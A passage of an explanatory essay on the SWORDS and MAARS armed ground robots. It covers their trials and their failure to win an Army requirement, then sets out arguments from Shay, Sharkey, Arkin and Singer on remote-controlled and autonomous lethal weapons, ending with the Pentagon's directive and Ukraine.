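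MAARS also had mobility problems. The soldiers at Fort Benning found it fast enough to keep up with them, but they wanted it to be able to sprint across gaps under fire, and they found it heavy and limited in difficult terrain. For longer distances it needed a utility vehicle with a ramp, which also carried ammunition and recharged the batteries. A squad traveling on foot would therefore have had trouble bringing it along.

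Some officers doubted that the robot could protect itself. Don Sando, who oversaw future requirements at Fort Benning, asked what would happen if a six-year-old put a rubbish bag over it: "Do you shoot the six year old?" In Magnuson (2010), *Efforts to Field New Kinds of Ground Robots Have Had Little Success*, the company's Bob Quinn dismissed this as "what-if-itis" among senior officers. He said that young soldiers understood the idea and that "the closer you are to being shot, the more interested you are".

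Tom Fields, a retired brigadier general, told Seffers that soldiers in trials of unmanned ground systems had quickly learned to sneak up behind the machines and flip them over or cover their cameras with a blanket. An enemy could also jam the radio. Fields still expected armed robots to be used to guard important sites.

By then Quinn was proposing much the same thing. He told Seffers that three Army units bound for Afghanistan wanted MAARS to help defend their bases, and that it would not be breaking down doors. Injured soldiers who had stayed behind could operate it, which answers England's objection about the lost rifleman. The proposal was also a retreat for Quinn, who had complained three years earlier that a robot confined to a fixed position might as well be a tripod. A MAARS that drove out to investigate an alarm would do more than a tripod, but it would no longer accompany a squad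 into battle.

### No requirement, no budget

When the company introduced MAARS, its executive William Ribich said the remaining challenge was training soldiers widely, not improving the technology. Before the Army could do that, it needed tactics for the robot, an approved requirement and money. Dean said in 2009 that Army units were writing requests for MAARS. Nine months later, Sando said nobody was clamouring for armed robots and no requirement documents were on the way, while the Marine general who handled urgent requests had not received one from the field. Both accounts could be true if the units' requests never got past their own headquarters.

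Prospects seemed better around 2011. Sando expected to finish a requirement that summer for a family of robots with an armed version, possibly available in 2013. Army testers had cleared soldiers to use MAARS but not to fire live rounds with it, so the units going to Afghanistan would have taken it with non-lethal weapons, though there is no record that they did. In October 2013 an Army official told CIO that the service had tested an armed robot but had not yet added one to its inventory (*US Army evaluates self-driving, machine gun-toting robots*, 2013). Several years later Magnuson found no armed ground robots in the US inventory and no program of record in either service.

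The loss of confidence after SWORDS probably contributed, but it was not the only reason. Hambling describes a similar project from the 1980s that ended after Congress raised concerns about armed robots, and a larger armed vehicle called RAMP that was waiting for money in 2013. Other companies' robots stalled too, so the design of MAARS was probably not the main obstacle. The more basic problem was that the Army would not write a requirement until someone had proved the robot useful, and it never paid for the test that might have proved it.

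More automation might have freed the operator, but customers did not want the decision to shoot automated. In a late 2013 presentation, *Armaments and Munitions for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Dean wrote, "Automatic engagement is not desired currently." He was describing demand rather than stating a principle, and "currently" left room for change. A Pentagon spokesperson likewise told Communications of the ACM that there were no emerging requirements for autonomous lethal robots.

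Dean did want weapons that could track a target and calculate how far ahead of it to aim. He also wanted them to load and clear themselves, since guns made for human hands are awkward for a robot. Marines had to reload MAARS by hand, either by bringing it back or by walking out to it. Finally, he wanted a gun that would be little or no use to an enemy who captured it, which would have answered one of England's objections.

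QinetiQ lists MAARS among its US business's robots in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* and calls it "combat-ready" and "field proven" in *MAARS® weaponized robot*. There is no record of any force using it in combat or adopting it as standard equipment, although Dean said in 2009 that the company was building it in small numbers for US Special Operations Command. The Army has since moved on to testing other armed ground robots, such as the MUTT in Defence Blog's *U.S. Army evaluates armed MUTT robotic vehicle*. It is unclear whether MAARS will stay on sale if Serco completes its purchase of QinetiQ's US business, which Law360's *Serco To Grow US Army Ties With $292M Buy Of Tech Supplier* describes as a missile-tracking services business.

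## What did these robots bring to the debate over armed and autonomous weapons?

SWORDS never fired in combat and no army adopted MAARS, but people on every side of the debate about armed robots used them as examples. Some were arguing about remote control, and whether a soldier should shoot people while watching through a robot's cameras, while others were arguing about autonomous weapons, though neither robot was one. SWORDS is useful evidence about remote control but much weaker evidence about autonomy, even though its critics most often cited it in arguments about autonomy.

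### The case for arming a robot

The simplest argument for SWORDS was that it made its operator harder to shoot. Bob Quinn of Foster-Miller told the Los Angeles Times that a Marine fresh out of boot camp called the robot "my invisibility cloak". Military officials often added that nobody had to feed a robot, or write a letter home when the enemy destroyed it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT, quoted by Strange Horizons, compared the question of using such robots to whether soldiers should have body armour, and called it a moral issue.

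An operator out of danger can also wait before firing, as Jason Montano later argued for MAARS. "A robot can shoot second," said Joe Dyer, who ran the military division of iRobot, Foster-Miller's main rival. In *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009), P. W. Singer gave the example of soldiers who burst into a room and have a split second to tell an enemy from a civilian. A robot can go in first and fire only at someone who has already fired.

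Supporters of SWORDS also said that it saw and aimed better than a soldier. Staff Sgt. Santiago Tordillos, who worked on bomb-disposal technology at Picatinny Arsenal, told the Los Angeles Times that a fixed mount with electronic firing removed most shooting errors. A soldier quoted by Singer said that an operator could use the cameras to read a name tag at 300 to 400 metres and see whether a man's weapon was on safe.

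Distance can make an operator calm, but it can also make killing easier. Singer took this worry seriously too, and cited an Army chaplain who feared that soldiers would come to see the enemy as "blips on a screen". Experience with SWORDS doesn't show which effect is stronger. Singer listed "sniping" among its uses, but the Army's project office had said in 2008 that nobody had yet used the gun in combat.

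According to Singer, the first ground robot to draw blood seems to have been the MARCBOT, a $5,000 scout that looks like a toy truck. One unit attached Claymore mines to its MARCBOTs and sent them down alleys where soldiers suspected an ambush. The unit did not wait for an approved armed robot, which suggests that soldiers wanted such weapons even though the Army never wrote a requirement for SWORDS.

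### Shay's case against it

Lisa Shay's 2010 paper for the Naval War College is the fullest argument against teleoperated ground robots like SWORDS. Shay set autonomy aside and argued, on grounds of law, strategy and military ethics, that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan should not use such robots to attack people.

The legal argument is about telling fighters from civilians, as the laws of war require. This was already hard in Iraq and Afghanistan, where insurgents wore no uniforms. A robot's operator has to do it with a camera and perhaps a microphone, and the camera has a narrower view and lower resolution than the eye. The operator is also close enough to the fighting that he has to watch his own surroundings. Shay concluded that a distracted soldier with a poor picture would make more unlawful mistakes.

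Both this and the story about name tags can be true, because a zoom lens shows fine detail in a small area and nothing outside it. That is good enough for a guard watching a road, who has time to look around, but much worse inside a house, where a child may run in from the side. Shay's argument is therefore strongest against house searches, which the developers of SWORDS had planned, and weakest against guard duty, which the robots did in Iraq.

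Shay also used a calculation to show why the operator could not work from the United States, as drone pilots do. Signals between continents go through a satellite 22,300 miles up, so the video takes about a quarter of a second to arrive and the operator's command takes another quarter to return. A robot moving at three feet per second, a slow walking pace, travels 18 inches in that half second. If it turns a corner and there is a bomb a foot away, it will hit the bomb before the order to stop arrives. Shay assumed that the operator decides instantly, but a reaction time of a quarter of a second would add nine inches.

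SWORDS differed from this example because its operator was nearby and used a direct radio link, but early versions reportedly had a far longer delay of up to eight seconds. At the same walking pace, the robot would have gone up to 24 feet before it responded.

Moving the operator closer solves the satellite problem but weakens the case for the robot. Concrete and steel block the radio signals, so in a town the operator has to be within a few dozen yards of the robot, according to Shay. That is safer than going through a door first, but the operator is still in danger.

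Shay's second argument came from the Army's counterinsurgency manual. The aim of counterinsurgency is to win the population's support for its government, which requires precise force and respect for civilians. The manual also says that it matters who uses force, meaning that local police are often preferable to foreign troops. Shay extended this point to machines. If a robot drove into a home and opened fire, she argued, the family would conclude that the Americans would rather risk killing innocent people than lose a soldier. Shay had no evidence of how Iraqis reacted to armed robots, and there was little to collect with only three of them on guard duty, but her inference from the doctrine is sensible.

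The third argument was that soldiers have a right to inflict harm partly because they accept the risk of suffering it. Shay worried that the Army was already losing this ethic. She described an officer who had served in the Balkans and told West Point cadets that nothing in the region was worth the life of one of his men.

Brooks's comparison with body armour is a good reply, since nobody thinks that armour makes a soldier less honourable. Shay's best answer is that a robot with a poor view of its target shifts the danger onto other people, which armour does not do. Much of the ethical argument then depends on the legal one. If cameras let a soldier see as well as being there would, it would be harder to say what was wrong with keeping the soldier safe.

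### Drones, soldiers' lives and cost

Shay considered three replies. The first was that the US already used armed Predator drones, so an armed ground robot was nothing new. She answered that a drone can reach places where there are no American troops, and can circle until its target is away from other people, whereas soldiers are a few hundred metres from a ground robot and could do the job themselves more quietly. She accepted that the robot's machine gun should do less unintended damage than a drone's missile.

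The second reply was that armed robots save lives, because those soldiers might otherwise die doing the job. Shay pointed out that an unarmed robot can already go into a building first and find out whether anyone attacks it. Arming it lets it shoot back, which she thought put civilians at too much risk. Her argument is persuasive for a building that soldiers can surround and leave alone, but less so if they have to go in anyway, because then someone will be shooting in those rooms with or without a robot.

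The third reply was about cost. Strange Horizons cited a Pentagon estimate that an average soldier costs about $4 million over a lifetime, and said a robot doing the same job would cost about a tenth of that. Shay noted that each robot needed its own operator and somebody to repair it, so an army with robots would need at least as many soldiers as before. She was right about machines like SWORDS, and the infantry made the same point when it complained about having to give up a rifleman for MAARS.

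Several of these objections apply only to remote control, so they could also serve as reasons to automate. An autonomous robot would not have to wait for a signal from its operator or distract a soldier from his own safety, and one person could supervise several of them. The objections about counterinsurgency and the military ethic apply to both kinds of robot, and probably more strongly to autonomous ones. Software would also have to tell civilians from fighters, which Shay thought no existing robot could do.

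### SWORDS as a warning about autonomy

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote about the three SWORDS robots in the Guardian two months after they reached Iraq. In *Robot wars are a reality*, Sharkey (2007) called their deployment the latest step towards a world in which robots decide whom to kill. He did not claim that SWORDS made such decisions, and he wrote that remote-controlled machines carry "only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike".

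Sharkey objected to the weapons he expected to follow remote-controlled robots. *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), a reworked version illustrated with a Foster-Miller photograph, predicted that autonomous weapons would arrive piecemeal and with little warning. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) gave a reason why remote control should lead to autonomy. Teleoperated robots are expensive and need many people to run them. The Army wanted one soldier to be able to launch an attack by many robots at once, and one person cannot drive several by remote control.

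Sharkey thought that such robots would break the laws of war. A programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the computer needs a definition of a civilian, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines one mainly as a person who is not a combatant. Sensors might recognise a human being, but not that a child with an empty rifle had been forced to carry it. There was also no formula for deciding how many civilian deaths a military gain could justify. Commanders sometimes judge this badly, but a court can hold them responsible, whereas it can't punish a robot.

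Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, drew the same distinction but reached a different conclusion. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, from an Army-funded project, Arkin and Moshkina separated robots that are an extension of the soldier from robots that make their own decisions about lethal force. They thought the ordinary ethics of weapons covered the first kind, which includes SWORDS, and their research was about the second.

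Arkin wanted to give such a robot what he called an artificial conscience. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes one part of it, the "ethical governor", which is software that checks a proposed lethal action against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. If the action breaks a constraint, the governor intervenes, has the robot plan again and warns the operator.

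The argument for trying resembles the sales talk for SWORDS. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argues that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target because it does not have to protect itself. The paper adds that a robot would not get angry or frightened, and need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as stressed people do. Dyer had made the first point about remote control, where a person still has to recognise the target. Arkin needed software that could recognise targets too, and he listed this among the "daunting problems" that remained.

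Arkin and Shay both drew on an Army medical team's 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians or damaged property unnecessarily, and only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Shay concluded that it was too early to give these troops a weapon that distanced them from the effects of their actions, while Arkin concluded that a machine might behave better than they did.

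The survey found that angry troops, and those who had lost a comrade, were more likely to mistreat civilians, which is some reason to take people out of the line of fire. But it predates the arrival of SWORDS in Iraq and covered human conduct, not robots, so it shows how serious the problem was but not whether distance or software would reduce it.

The press conflated armed robots with autonomous ones. Der Spiegel's *Killer Robots Are Now Reality* (2007) opened with the three SWORDS robots in Iraq, which it said were "charged with hunting down insurgents", and suggested that such machines might one day disobey immoral orders. The robots actually stood guard behind sandbags, and they had no software that could evaluate or refuse an order. Sharkey feared that the military would use the promise of an artificial conscience to calm opposition to autonomous weapons before the weapons were fit for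 use.

Arkin also had a connection to the company, though this doesn't make his argument wrong. His slides *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007) openly list private consulting for Foster-Miller among his past defence work. He later became more specific about his argument's limits. In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014), he excluded counterinsurgency, the kind of war to which the Army had sent SWORDS. He would have allowed autonomous robots only for special missions such as clearing rooms and protecting a perimeter, two of the jobs the developers had planned for SWORDS.

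Singer was mainly concerned with responsibility. In 2002 an American pilot mistakenly bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four. A hearing found him guilty of dereliction of duty. If an autonomous aircraft had done the same, the blame might fall on the programmer, the squadron commander or the officer who approved its use. Singer reported that military lawyers did not know which. He proposed that robots acting on their own should have only non-lethal weapons and that a person should authorise anything lethal. That rule could apply to a robot like MAARS, which has a loudspeaker and a laser as well as a machine gun.

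### What a loose wire can prove

Foster-Miller admitted three uncommanded movements, all during testing, and attributed them to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that shut down. It is not obvious what such faults have to do with autonomous weapons.

The strongest argument that these robots brought nothing to the debate is that the central question about autonomy is one of judgment. Sharkey doubted that software could recognise a civilian, and Arkin hoped that one day it could. SWORDS was never used to test this, so its record doesn't support either view. A bad solder joint would have been just as serious on a bomb-disposal robot. If radio delay was part of the trouble, an autonomous robot might have avoided it because it would not need a constant signal.

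The strongest opposing argument is that an autonomous weapon can also fail mechanically. Arkin's governor, which can stop the software from choosing an unlawful shot, can't keep the barrel from drifting after the software has chosen a lawful one. Singer made a similar point when he called it "a big assumption" that a robot would be free of software bugs and hardware failures. A person at the controls may also notice a gun moving when it shouldn't and cut the power, as the SWORDS kill switch allowed. With nobody watching, the same fault could last longer and do more harm.

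The second answer is right about reliability. SWORDS was a fairly simple armed robot, yet it reached soldiers after two years of delays and still did not have their commanders' trust, which is a reason to demand more testing of a complicated one. The first answer is right about judgment, because the experience with SWORDS is not evidence about whether a computer can distinguish a civilian from a combatant.

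The robots are also indirectly connected to autonomous weapons through the pressure to automate. Strange Horizons argued in 2008 that the difficulty of controlling robots by radio would "inevitably" strengthen the case for autonomous ones. Sharkey identified cost as another incentive. Both incentives are real, but they may not prevail. Dennis Gormley, a missile specialist who answered Sharkey in Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*, thought that fears of robots running amok ignored how slowly armed forces accept technology that replaces their own people.

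For the next decade, events were closer to Gormley's view. In 2013, Foster-Miller's customers did not want automatic engagement. In the U.S. Army War College's *Armed Robotic Systems Emergence* (2017), Robert Bunker wrote that armed robots had no artificial intelligence and that soldiers operated most of them. This shows that the step from SWORDS to autonomy was not a short one, but it does not refute Sharkey, who had warned of a gradual change and gave no date for it.

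### From SWORDS to the Pentagon's directive

In November 2012 the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it revised in 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. There is no proof that the SWORDS affair influenced the directive. Arkin's 2014 slides mention both but don't link them.

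According to the slides, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons on 19 November 2012, two days before the date of the directive. That was too late for the call to have prompted the directive. A call for a moratorium followed at the UN Human Rights Council in April 2013. Arkin preferred a moratorium to a ban.

SWORDS more plausibly influenced the campaigners. Sharkey opened his 2007 article with it, and by 2008 he was proposing a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the laws of war. He said in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) that the military's use of unmanned vehicles to kill had moved him to seek publicity. His *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped* (December 2012) supported the Human Rights Watch report. But SWORDS was probably a minor influence even on the campaigners, because Predator drones had flown 250,000 hours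 by June 2007 and, unlike SWORDS, had killed people.

In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), Sharkey later called SWORDS "essentially a test of concept" that had influenced the next generation of armed ground robots. It plainly influenced MAARS, but his modest claim concerns hardware rather than policy.

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva in 2014 but had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025. By then, armed UGVs were fighting in Ukraine, mostly under remote control. Shay's argument about winning over a population matters less in a war between two armies, but her point about what an operator can see through a camera still applies wherever civilians remain near the front. Radio jamming is common in Ukraine, which gives both sides a reason to want robots that depend less on their operators.
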